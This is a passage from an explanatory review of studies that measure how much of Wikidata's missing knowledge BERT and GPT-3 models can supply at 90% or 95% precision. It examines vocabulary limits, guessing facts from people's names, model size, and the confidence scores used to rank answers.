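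The drop can't be divided exactly between this limit and missing knowledge, because the study doesn't report the share of multi-token names for each relation. If half the manufacturers in WD-Known had multi-token names and BERT did as well on the other half as on LAMA, R@P90 could be about 0.43, provided that BERT's wrong answers on the multi-token half had low probabilities. The actual value is 0.03. Either far more than half of the names were multi-token, or the wrong answers on those names ranked high enough to keep precision below 90%, or BERT lacked most of the facts.

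The pattern across relations suggests that both causes matter. Performance fell least on the language relations, where most well-known languages have one-word names, and fell almost to nothing on "member of", where many organisations have long names. LAMA has only 225 questions for that relation, probably because few organisations' names fit in one token. But a person's language is also unusually easy to guess from their name, so the small fall for native language doesn't show that BERT knew the facts about obscure people. A Wikidata editor can't use the answer in either case, but a model that can output longer names would fix only one of the two problems.

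Veseli and colleagues also checked which properties of a relation correlated with R@P90. Relations with more distinct objects, or with answers spread more evenly across objects (higher entropy), tended to have a lower R@P90. Relations with more objects in BERT's vocabulary tended to have a higher R@P90, as did, more weakly, relations where a larger share of subjects had only one correct object. These properties tend to occur together. For example, there are far fewer languages than companies, and language names are shorter. With only 41 relations, most with an R@P90 near zero, a few language relations could produce all four correlations, so we can't tell from them which property matters most.

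### Better prompts, further training and new words

In the BERT study, the researchers then tried to raise R@P90 for eight relations, chosen to vary in topic and in how well BERT had done on them. They trained on 80% of the facts and tested on the rest, with no subject appearing in both sets.

One method comes from *AutoPrompt* (2020), which searches for a better prompt automatically. The search starts with several placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank. It replaces them one at a time with whichever tokens make the correct answers in the training data most probable, without changing BERT's parameters. The resulting prompts are often gibberish.

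The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, which means continuing its training, on each relation's facts separately. In a further version they added up to 2,000 of the relation's objects to the vocabulary as single tokens before fine-tuning. R@P90 on the test facts was:

| Relation | As released | AutoPrompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with added vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
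| Spoken language | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Religion | 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Citizenship | 0 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Original language of film | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Manufacturer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Developer | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.11 |
| Headquarters | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.12** | **0.20** | **0.24** | **0.29** |

The averages don't show that fine-tuning improved results for all five relations whose answers are languages, countries or religions, and worsened them for the three whose answers are companies or cities. For companies and cities, the fine-tuned models produced the beginnings of the right names, such as "Len" for Lenovo, "Xiao" for Xiaomi and "Wind" for Windhoek, which the scoring counted as wrong. Once "Xiaomi" was a single token, a model could output it whole, and the results for manufacturers and developers rose above those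 of the original BERT.

This is the best evidence that the vocabulary limited BERT's results, but it doesn't show how much BERT learned about these companies in its original training. The new tokens weren't part of that training, so the model has to learn when to use them from the fine-tuning facts. Even with the added names, the result for manufacturers is 0.15, far below the 0.86 on LAMA.

Veseli and colleagues also tried changing the scoring instead of the model. They used a hand-built dictionary to count "French" as a correct answer for "France", and a similar one for religions. R@P90 rose only to 0.01 for citizenship and 0.02 for religion, so those templates had problems besides the wrong form of the answer. For example, "Albert Einstein is a ___ citizen" can also produce "local", which fits the sentence but is useless in a database.

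### Stored facts or learned patterns

Such gains may mean that BERT already held the facts and that a better prompt was enough to retrieve them. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% with better prompts, and argued that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) likewise found that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals.

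Tuning may instead teach the model which answers are common. Cao and colleagues built a dataset with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation equally frequent. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new dataset. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation still covered 52% of the questions on average, although the five most frequent correct answers covered under 8%.

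They then hid the subject as well as the object, to see what BERT would predict from the template alone. Templates scored better the closer these predictions were to the distribution of answers in LAMA. For "work location", the template "[subject] was born in ___" scored 40.3%, while "[subject] used to work in ___", which actually expresses the relation, scored 11.0%.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran a more direct test by resetting BERT-large's parameters to random values, erasing its original training, and then fine-tuning it on Wikidata facts that did not overlap with LAMA. It still correctly answered 19.6% of the LAMA questions they used, compared with 54.9% for the normal BERT-large after the same fine-tuning. A randomised version of the smaller BERT correctly answered 70% of the questions about manufacturers and 56% of those about "member of". These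 models could not have known the facts, so they presumably learned patterns like the ones Zhong and colleagues found with a simple word-counting classifier, for example that a subject with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA.

They also divided LAMA into facts that such controls could predict from the training data and those they couldn't. AutoPrompt raised accuracy over the handwritten templates from 41.5% to 68.2% on the predictable facts, but only from 24.3% to 26.7% on the unpredictable ones. One of its prompts, "[subject] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", produced "bishop" for every question about positions held. Their own method, which tunes numerical vectors instead of words, reached 33.0% on the unpredictable facts. So tuning can bring out some stored facts, but most of AutoPrompt's gain on LAMA probably came from patterns in the training data.

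Always guessing the most common answer is less likely to raise R@P90 than accuracy. In the training data that Zhong and colleagues used, 60% of people had French as their native language. Always answering "French" with the same confidence would be 60% accurate on similar data, but its R@P90 would be zero because no confidence threshold would bring precision up to 90%. BERT's improvements in R@P90 on WD-Known therefore can't come just from learning the most common answer, unless that answer is right at least 90% of the time.

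They could, however, come from names. Perhaps 90% of people with typically Swedish names are native speakers of Swedish, and a model can learn this without learning anything about any individual. Veseli and colleagues did not fine-tune a randomised BERT on WD-Known, so the share of the gains that comes from such patterns is unknown, but it is probably large for native language. Annotators later accepted 82% of a sample of BERT's new native-language facts, though only 16% of the subjects had an English Wikipedia article.

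*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* defines a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context, and as known only if the model gets it right however the question is phrased. BERT's answers change so much with the template that many of its facts would not count as known, and a correct guess from a name might not even count as encoded.

A correct guess is as useful in a database as a remembered fact, but guesses based on names produce errors mainly for people whose names suggest the wrong country, such as immigrants and their descendants. Poerner and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, whose native language BERT gave as Italian. Precision for such people could be far below 90% even when the accepted answers as a whole meet that target. Raising the confidence threshold won't help much if BERT's confidence is as high for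 misleading names as for helpful ones.

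## Three model sizes compared at 90% and 95% precision

BERT's results on WD-Known reflect both what the model had learned and the limit of one blank per answer. Veseli and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3 models, which can write names of any length. Their study, released as a preprint in October 2023 and presented at a conference that December, reports R@P95 and R@P90 for three models. BERT-large has 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), while the GPT-3 models are text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion, and text-davinci-003, with 175 billion. The researchers used 1,000 samples from WD-Known for each relation. At 90% precision, davinci could supply about a fifth of the facts on average, while curie did no better than BERT.

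All three models are now several generations old. OpenAI withdrew both GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody can rerun the comparison.

### Results with every answer kept

Veseli and colleagues first scored davinci, GPT-4 and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) without any threshold. Their tables cover 22 of the 41 relations, which Veseli and colleagues describe on their project page as the best-performing ones. The averages over these relations were:

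| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

ChatGPT found the most true answers but listed wrong ones alongside them. Asked who developed the video game *The Incredible Hulk*, it named seven companies, while the reference answer appears to have been only one of them, Edge of Reality. Of the 66 precision figures (three models on 22 relations), only davinci's 0.91 for the language of a written work is above 90%.

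Davinci's prompt included eight solved examples, while the chat models got a plain question asking for a list. This difference may explain some odd gaps, such as a precision of 0.73 for davinci and 0.21 for GPT-4 on "subclass of". Wikidata could classify a bulldog as a dog, a mammal or an animal, and solved examples show which level it uses. GPT-4 still had the higher F1 on 12 of the 22 relations.

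The researchers needed a confidence score for each answer to apply a threshold. They used token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface gave directly only for the GPT-3 models. They also justified using GPT-3 by arguing that the chat models had not outperformed it without a threshold. That argument is weak, because two models with the same average precision can differ widely in R@P90.

### Results with a threshold

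The table below gives the thresholded results for all 22 relations. The last row averages the rows above, weighting each relation equally. These averages are not in the study.

| Relation | BERT, R@P95 | Curie, R@P95 | Davinci, R@P95 | BERT, R@P90 | Curie, R@P90 | Davinci, R@P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of written work | 0 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Native language | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
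| Spoken language | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Owned by | 0 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Subclass of | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Host country | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Original language of film | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Capital | 0.02 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Official language | 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Citizenship | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.24 |
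| Developer | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Place of formation | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Jurisdiction | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Named after | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Instrument played | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Player's position | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Record label | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Religion | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 |
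| Part of | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Continent | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Diplomatic relations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Country of origin | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | **0.03** | **0.02** | **0.09** | **0.06** | **0.06** | **0.21** |

Curie is about 20 times the size of BERT, but their average recall is almost the same. Davinci is about 26 times the size of curie, and its average recall is more than three times as high. At 90% precision, davinci beats BERT on 19 relations, ties on one, and loses on religion and official language, the latter by 0.01.

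These averages cover only the best 22 of the 41 relations, so they overstate performance across the full set. If davinci had scored zero on the other 19, its average R@P90 over all 41 would be 0.11. The same assumption gives BERT 0.03, which matches the average over all 41 relations in the earlier BERT study.

Gaps of a few hundredths mean little, since BERT's score for religion is 0.07 here and exactly 0 in the BERT study, which used up to 100,000 subject-relation pairs instead of 1,000 samples. The study reports davinci's coverage for written works at the 90% target as 0.76, but it should be 1, because precision was 0.91 with every answer kept. The published figures may be recall, even though the study defines them as coverage, since 0.76 is close to davinci's recall of 0.78 with every answer kept. Alternatively, the researchers may have stopped at an early drop in precision, or scored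 the two tests differently.

The study also reports davinci's precision without a threshold, so we can estimate how much of the shortfall comes from the confidence score. If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the share of answers a model could keep would be at most its overall precision divided by the target precision. At a 90% target, that limit averages about 0.59 for davinci over the 22 relations, but the actual figure is 0.21, so most of the loss comes from poor ranking. For "part of", only 17% of davinci's answers were right, so no confidence score could have raised R@P90 above 0.19. For continents, 61% were right, and a perfect ranking could have kept about two thirds of the answers instead of 1%.

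Inconsistent labels may have caused some continent answers to count as wrong. In the study's example prompts, Wikidata's answer is "North America" for the St. Lawrence River but "Americas" for a Mexican mountain, Cerro Tenán. A model that answers "North America" both times is marked wrong on the mountain, and its confidence could not predict that.

### Other differences between the models

The differences between the averages can't be attributed to size alone, because the three models differ in many other ways. Unlike BERT, the GPT-3 models generate text from left to right, can produce long names, were trained on a much larger body of web text and were given solved examples to follow. The two GPT-3 models also differ from each other in training, since OpenAI counted text-davinci-003, unlike curie, among its later GPT-3.5 models.

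BERT's zero for the language of written works probably comes from the prompt. Names of languages are usually single tokens, so the one-blank limit hardly matters. But "was written in" can be followed by a year or a place as well as a language, and BERT had no examples to show that a language was wanted.

The BERT study has better evidence that recall doesn't depend only on model size. It fine-tuned BERT-large on eight relations, six of which are in the table above. With the added vocabulary, fine-tuned BERT averaged an R@P90 of 0.36 on those six, compared with 0.31 for davinci and 0.16 for the original BERT. Fine-tuned BERT did far better than davinci on religion (0.27 against 0.02). On the other five relations (native language, spoken language, citizenship, developer and film language), their averages were practically equal, at 0.38 and 0.37, although BERT has one five-hundredth of davinci's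 parameters. BERT had the advantage of training on up to 80,000 subject-relation pairs for each relation. But Wikidata has such training data for any common relation, so someone filling its gaps could fine-tune a model the same way.

In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) separated architecture from size more carefully. They turned each question into a set of sentences, one for each possible answer, and checked whether the model gave the true sentence the highest probability. This method works for models that fill in blanks and for models that write left to right, whatever the length of the answer. Random guessing would score 4.7%.

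| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 19.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 19.0% |
| OPT-350M | 350 million | 19.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 43.8% |
| OPT-30B | 30 billion | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 62.4% |

At around 350 million parameters, architecture made almost no difference. Within the OPT family, a 19-fold increase in size more than doubled accuracy. The increase in size from BERT to curie is nearly the same, but average R@P90 didn't change. Llama-2-7B, a newer model with different training, easily beat an OPT model four times its size. Training can therefore matter as much as size, and may explain much of davinci's lead over curie.

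Curie may have done no better than BERT because WD-Known is full of obscure subjects, whereas Wiland and colleagues chose well-known ones for their test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers a model of this difference, in which larger models remember facts that appear less often in their training text. For facts of a given obscurity, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as model size increases, staying near zero for small models and then climbing steeply. On obscure facts, both BERT and curie could be on the flat part of the curve. R@P90 exaggerates the curve's shape because it can jump after a small rise in accuracy, so curie may have known more than BERT but not enough to score higher. The study that compared them doesn't give curie's precision without a threshold, which would have helped to settle this.

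Curie and BERT have similar averages but are strong on different relations. At 90% precision, curie does better on six relations, including written works and ownership, and BERT does better on seven, including official and spoken languages.

### Between 90% and 95%

For native language, the best model depends on the precision target. At 95% precision, recall is 0.43 for BERT, 0.22 for davinci and 0.11 for curie, so BERT, the smallest model, is the best choice for an editor who needs that precision. At 90%, recall is 0.70 for davinci, 0.60 for curie and 0.58 for BERT. BERT's most confident answers were more reliable than davinci's, but davinci had a larger number of reasonably good answers at lower confidence.

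Davinci's results change even more on some other relations. Lowering the precision target from 95% to 90% raises recall from 0.01 to 0.47 for "spoken language", from 0.01 to 0.34 for "host country", and from 0 to 0.37 for "subclass of", but only from 0.37 to 0.39 for "owned by". In a sample of 1,000, 0.01 means about ten answers (anything from 5 to 14 rounds to it), and 0.47 means about 470.

A few confident errors can cause a jump like this. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, ranked by confidence. The first ten are right and the next five are wrong. Of the next 300, every 25th is wrong. After that, each group of ten has seven right answers followed by three wrong ones. The table shows how many answers the longest-prefix rule keeps, and how many it would keep if the five early errors had been right.

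| Target | Five early answers wrong | Five early answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 333 |
| 90% | 393 | 422 |

The five early errors barely affect recall at 90% precision, but at 95% they cut it from 0.33 to 0.01. Offsetting each error takes 19 right answers at a 95% target but only nine at 90%. At 95%, the five errors therefore require 95 right answers, in addition to those needed to offset later errors, and the mostly correct part of the list ends before there are enough. If Veseli and colleagues stopped at the first drop below the target, even one early error would be enough to cause the fall in recall. For example, ten right answers followed by a wrong one give a precision of 10/11, or 90.9%, so a 95% rule would stop there while a 90% rule would continue.

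The same jump can happen without unusual errors among the top-ranked answers. If about 7% of the answers are wrong throughout the first 470, precision settles near 93%, above the 90% target but below the 95% one. Those 7% could also be correct answers marked wrong, if Wikidata lacks about one in 15 of the languages that davinci correctly names. The study doesn't include the precision curves that would distinguish these explanations.

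Chance also affects the result. If 95% of a large pool of answers are correct, the share correct in a random sample of 470 will typically be about one percentage point higher or lower. A list that truly meets the 95% target could easily miss it in a sample of this size. Davinci's precision on a long list of answers about spoken languages is probably in the low nineties, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it has only ten reliable answers.

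Veseli and colleagues are generous in writing that GPT-3 can reproduce existing statements at over 95% precision "on many relations", since davinci's R@P95 is above 0.10 on five of the 22 relations. At 90% precision, the number rises to 11.

### Facts a model can guess from a name

Most of the best results are on questions about languages. A model can often guess a person's language from their name, as BERT did, and the title of a scientific paper usually shows which language the paper is in. There is no such clue to who released an album or who employs a chemist. Veseli and colleagues suggest this explanation, noting that GPT does well where the wording of a name reveals the answer.

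One can test the idea by dividing the 22 relations into the six where names are an obvious clue (five about languages, plus citizenship) and the other 16. Davinci's average R@P90 is 0.46 on the first group and 0.12 on the second, while BERT's is 0.19 and 0.01. Even davinci does badly on the relations that most clearly require having read the fact, scoring 0.11 for developers and 0.02 for record labels. It scored 0 for employers, a relation not among the 22.

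Human checks of BERT's answers show a similar pattern. Veseli and colleagues had annotators judge 50 confident new answers for each of seven relations, and recorded how many of the subjects had an English Wikipedia article. For citizenship, only 8% of the subjects had an article, but 90% of the answers were judged correct. For manufacturers, 10% had an article and just 22% of the answers were judged correct. For developers, 74% had an article and 62% of the answers were judged correct. BERT could predict citizenship without having read about most of the people in Wikipedia, but it needed to have read about the products. For example, it correctly named Cyanide as the developer of *Pro Cycling Manager 2015*, although nothing in that title hints at the company.

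Names are a better guide to language than to nationality, which may be why davinci gets 0.70 for native language but 0.24 for citizenship. A person with a Spanish name could be from any of about 20 countries. In one of the study's examples, GPT-3 answered "Mexico" for Luis Alfredo López, whom Wikidata lists as a Honduran citizen.

Four relations outside the language group don't fit the division. Davinci scores 0.39 on "owned by", 0.37 on "subclass of", 0.34 on host country and 0.31 on capitals, but averages 0.04 on the remaining 12. One possible reason is that the subject's name often contains the answer. Poerner and colleagues removed all such questions from LAMA, which included 34% of the questions for "owned by" (reducing them from 687 to 451), 51% for "subclass of" and 24% for capitals, but just one of the 429 for record labels. BERT-large's accuracy then fell from 34.8% to 14.6% on "owned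 by" and from 33.5% to 6.8% on "subclass of".

Copying from the name can't be the whole explanation, though. The same filter removed 38% of the developer questions and 75% of those for "named after", and davinci scores only 0.11 and 0.07 on these. LAMA's subjects also differ from WD-Known's, so the percentages may not apply to WD-Known. The small change for "owned by" between the two targets suggests that davinci had a block of about 370 nearly faultless answers, followed by much worse ones. Either an easy pattern in some of the names or a few owners with many similar items would produce that. The study doesn't show which answers were in the block.

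### Whether a good guess counts as knowledge

Poerner and colleagues doubt that correctly guessing a fact from a name counts as knowledge. They asked the smaller version of BERT for the language of four French-speaking actors besides Daniel Ceccaldi, and of those four it got only Jean Marais right. It answered Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

They then tried to measure how much of BERT's score came from such guesses. For each part of a person's name, they asked BERT which language the name was common in. They dropped the original question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three. This removed more than half of the native-language questions, and BERT-large's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 58.6%. The remaining 58.6% isn't necessarily knowledge either, because French is so common among LAMA's answers that a model could get many of these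 questions right by defaulting to French.

The BERT study by Veseli and colleagues presents this behaviour as a strength, a "surprisingly strong" ability to generalise to facts the model never saw. Its example is the film *Il mio paese*, whose original language BERT correctly gave as Italian. Their GPT study lists the same behaviour under limitations, as a source of demographic bias.

Wikidata's editors have reason to care whether a correct answer was a guess. As both studies note, Wikidata generally discourages statistical inferences, and it expects statements to have references. An editor can look for a source for a fact that a model learned from text, but a guess based on a surname may have no source. Such a guess also adds little that readers couldn't work out from the name, and it doesn't help people who look up someone's native language partly because the obvious guess might be wrong.

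Much of davinci's improvement over BERT is on relations where guessing works, so it may partly reflect better guessing from names. Developers and places of formation are harder to guess, so the gains there are better evidence that davinci had stored more facts, but they are much smaller (from 0.04 to 0.11 and from 0 to 0.08, respectively).

### Was davinci near a ceiling?

Veseli and colleagues suggest that models larger than davinci may not improve on these scores. They had no larger model to test at fixed precision, so their evidence comes from *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 language models on about 18,000 simple factual questions. Among the four versions of Meta's LLaMA, accuracy rose from 12.1% with 7 billion parameters to 14.4% with 13 billion and 18.2% with 33 billion, then slipped to 17.8% with 65 billion. Sun and colleagues took this as support for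 their hypothesis that, once a model is large enough, the amount of training data matters more.

One step without improvement is weak evidence for a ceiling. The 0.4-point drop is about what chance alone could produce with this many questions. The lack of a gain is harder to dismiss, since the earlier steps averaged almost three points per doubling, but it comes from a single pair of models, both much smaller than davinci.

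Plain accuracy can also miss improvements that matter for a precision target. Sun and colleagues let models answer "unsure". In Falcon, another model family, accuracy rose only from 9.5% with 7 billion parameters to 10.8% with 40 billion. But the smaller version declined to answer 33% of the questions and the larger one 48%. Among the questions they answered, the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 21%.

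Later evidence counts against a ceiling. Li tested 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points, and the trend continued well past 175 billion parameters. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports the same pattern for 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, as well as consistent differences between families, with Llama models above the trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it.

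Li argues that facts such as the founding year of an obscure museum can't be compressed. A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it needs parameters to store each such fact separately. Consistent with this, newer models in Li's sample showed no significant gain in factual knowledge over older ones of the same size. Wiland and colleagues, however, found a large gap between OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, which are similar in size. Perhaps OPT was unusually poorly trained, or differences between model families average out over time.

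Sun and colleagues' hypothesis about training data is harder to test, because larger models are usually trained on more data. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian-first models, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. On a quiz, accuracy rose by about 20 points for each tenfold increase in size, reaching 65.0% for the largest model, which has 6 billion parameters. Size therefore helps even when the data stay the same, at least up to that size.

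Larger models also do better on obscure facts. The questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) concern little-known facts with more than one account. Open-weight models under 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5.48% of the time on average, and the best model above a trillion did so 52.38% of the time. But Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Many of WD-Known's subjects are probably at least as obscure.

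None of these later studies measured R@P90. Higher accuracy raises the limit on how many answers a user could keep at 90% precision, but davinci fell far below its limit because its confidence scores ranked its answers poorly. A larger model with equally poor confidence scores could answer many more questions correctly and still produce few answers that an editor could safely accept.

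## How the confidence score and the prompt change the result

Davinci's low recall came mostly from a poor ranking, and the ranking depends on the confidence score that researchers choose. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* compares two ways of accepting facts from the same run. The system's fixed rule kept 63% of the correct facts at 94% precision. A trained score built from 22 features kept about 77% at the same precision, with no change to the language model or its answers.

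The confidence score can also change which model looks best. In *Auto-Fill*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on filling blank cells in tables. Gemini 3 Pro and o3-pro, two large reasoning models, had the highest plain accuracy (0.786 and 0.757), but neither had the highest recall at 90% precision. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' confidence scores.

### What the first token misses

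GPT-3 writes an answer one token at a time, and the GPT study ranked answers by the probability of the first token alone. This works badly when many names start the same way. In the study's prompt for employers, six of the eight solved examples had universities as answers, and three of those began with "University of". If GPT-3 strongly favored a university but no particular one, it might give "University" a probability of 0.9, then "of" 0.95, then "Tokyo" 0.2. The full name would have a probability of about 0.17, but the answer would be ranked at 0.9, above an answer of "Google" for another person at 0.6. Errors like this may have contributed to davinci's score of 0 for employers, though employers are also hard to know.

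A correct answer can also get a low confidence score. If a model splits its probability between "MIT" and "Massachusetts", each gets a low score even though both lead to the same employer.

Lists cause another problem. In one solved example, Rosa Estaràs has two native languages, Spanish and Catalan, and the first token covers only Spanish. Scoring each item separately doesn't fix this because, as Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023) point out in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, the items a model has already written affect the probabilities of later ones. After "Spanish", a model might give "Catalan" a probability of 0.8 as the second language, even if it would rarely name Catalan first.

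For short answers with one right value, the first token is a better guide to correctness than these cases suggest. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two quiz datasets. Their score measures how concentrated the probabilities of the 100 most likely first tokens are. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that compares ten further answers by meaning and 0.700 for asking the model how confident it is. They claim only that their score matches the ten-answer method, because its advantage was statistically significant in three of six comparisons. They also warn that the score won't catch false answers that the model gives a high probability. These errors do the most damage when the target is 90% precision.

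### "Don't know" examples and web snippets

Veseli and colleagues tried two changes to davinci's prompt. In the first, half of the solved examples were questions GPT-3 couldn't answer, with "Don't know" as the answer. In the second, they searched Google for the subject and relation and added the top result's snippet to the prompt. The table gives recall at 95% precision, then at 90%.

| Relation | Standard prompt | "Don't know" examples | Web snippet |
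|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.22 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0 / 0 |
| Spoken language | 0.01 / 0.47 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 |
| Citizenship | 0.01 / 0.24 | 0 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Developer | 0 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0 / 0 |
| Place of formation | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0 / 0.01 |
| Continent | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Employer | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0 / 0 |

For native language, the "Don't know" examples more than doubled recall at 95% precision but left it about the same at 90%. They probably removed some confident errors near the top of the ranking. For spoken language, recall at 90% precision fell from 0.47 to 0.04. Veseli and colleagues call the effect unsystematic and don't explain the fall.

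The examples in the prompt may be part of the reason. The spoken-language prompt gives "Don't know" as the answer for Ingeborg Heintze and Adam Budak, whose names suggest German and Polish. Such examples may discourage guessing from names, which davinci probably relied on. Precision on its long list of spoken languages was also probably not far above 90%, so a small decline could have excluded most of the list. It is unclear from the study whether "Don't know" responses stayed in the ranking, where they would count as confident errors.

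The snippets removed nearly all recall at both targets. Veseli and colleagues attribute this to misleading snippets, which hurt high-confidence answers more than helpful snippets improved them. The snippet for Luis Alfredo López, the Honduran whom GPT-3 called Mexican, congratulated a Luis "Alfredo" Lopez from Southern California on joining a truck drivers' hall of fame. Snippets that contained the right answer could also hurt. For Andrei Krasilnikov's native language, the snippet listed Russian as "native or bilingual" alongside English, French and Spanish, and GPT-3 returned all four, starting with Spanish.

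This explanation is plausible because confident errors count heavily at strict precision targets. But the test used only one search result for each obscure subject, so it is weak evidence about better retrieval. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that calibration worsened when all ten retrieved passages were unhelpful and became very good when one of the ten was helpful. In *Look It Up* (2025), web search made commercial models more accurate but also overconfident. Neither result settles what happens to R@P90, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence.

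A prompt can change how a confidence score ranks answers even when the answers stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed the answers of five open models on four datasets and measured the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.568 after a bare question, hardly better than chance, and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The mean score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold chosen under one prompt could accept far too many or too few answers under another. Under the original prompt, switching between scoring the first token and scoring the whole answer changed the area by only 0.026 on average, so for short answers the prompt can matter much more than the choice between those two scores.

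### Other confidence scores

Researchers have several alternatives to the first-token probability. Some need access that companies selling closed models may not provide.

| Confidence score | How to compute it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, or take their geometric mean | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | Text only |
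| True-or-false check | Ask the model whether its answer is true, and use the probability of "True" | Token probabilities, or text only if one asks repeatedly and counts |
| Agreement | Ask the same question 10 or 20 times and count the matching answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Group repeated answers by meaning and measure how spread out they are | Text only if one counts answers; token probabilities if one weights them |
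| Trained probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, using answers labelled right or wrong | The model's weights, plus labels |

Using the probability of the whole answer corrects the "University of Tokyo" error, because the low probability of "Tokyo" now counts. But multiplying token probabilities penalises long names, so researchers often use their geometric mean instead, which is about 0.56 in that example.

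Both versions are less informative for models that reason before answering. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that after a wrong chain of reasoning, the model can assign high probability to the tokens of the wrong answer. Turning reasoning off can lose correct answers, though. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models could recall over 10% of the facts only when they reasoned first.

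Stated confidence is the easiest score to get from a closed model, but it ranks answers poorly. Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer and a plausible wrong one to the same question. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence, and in 46% of pairs they gave both answers the same number. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that two models used at most 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so a long list of answers would contain many ties.

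A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who the answer appears to come from. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence.

Agreement and semantic entropy are both based on the idea that a model's answers vary less across samples when they are more likely to be correct. Suppose ten samples give "New York City" four times, "NYC" three times and "Boston" three times. Agreement on the exact wording is 0.4, but grouping by meaning raises it to 0.7. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*, semantic entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, or 0.61 here. It is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing.

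A trained confidence score can combine any of these with other evidence, but it may learn shortcuts. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, most versions of the score gave the most weight to a flag for one type of relation. That weight reflected how often relations of that type were correct in the collection studied, and the paper recommends removing the flag before using the score elsewhere.

### When every sample repeats the same error

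A model can also repeat a wrong answer every time. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one general quiz dataset and two medical ones. A large share of Qwen3 4B's answers on the general quiz had a semantic entropy near zero, including both correct and wrong ones.

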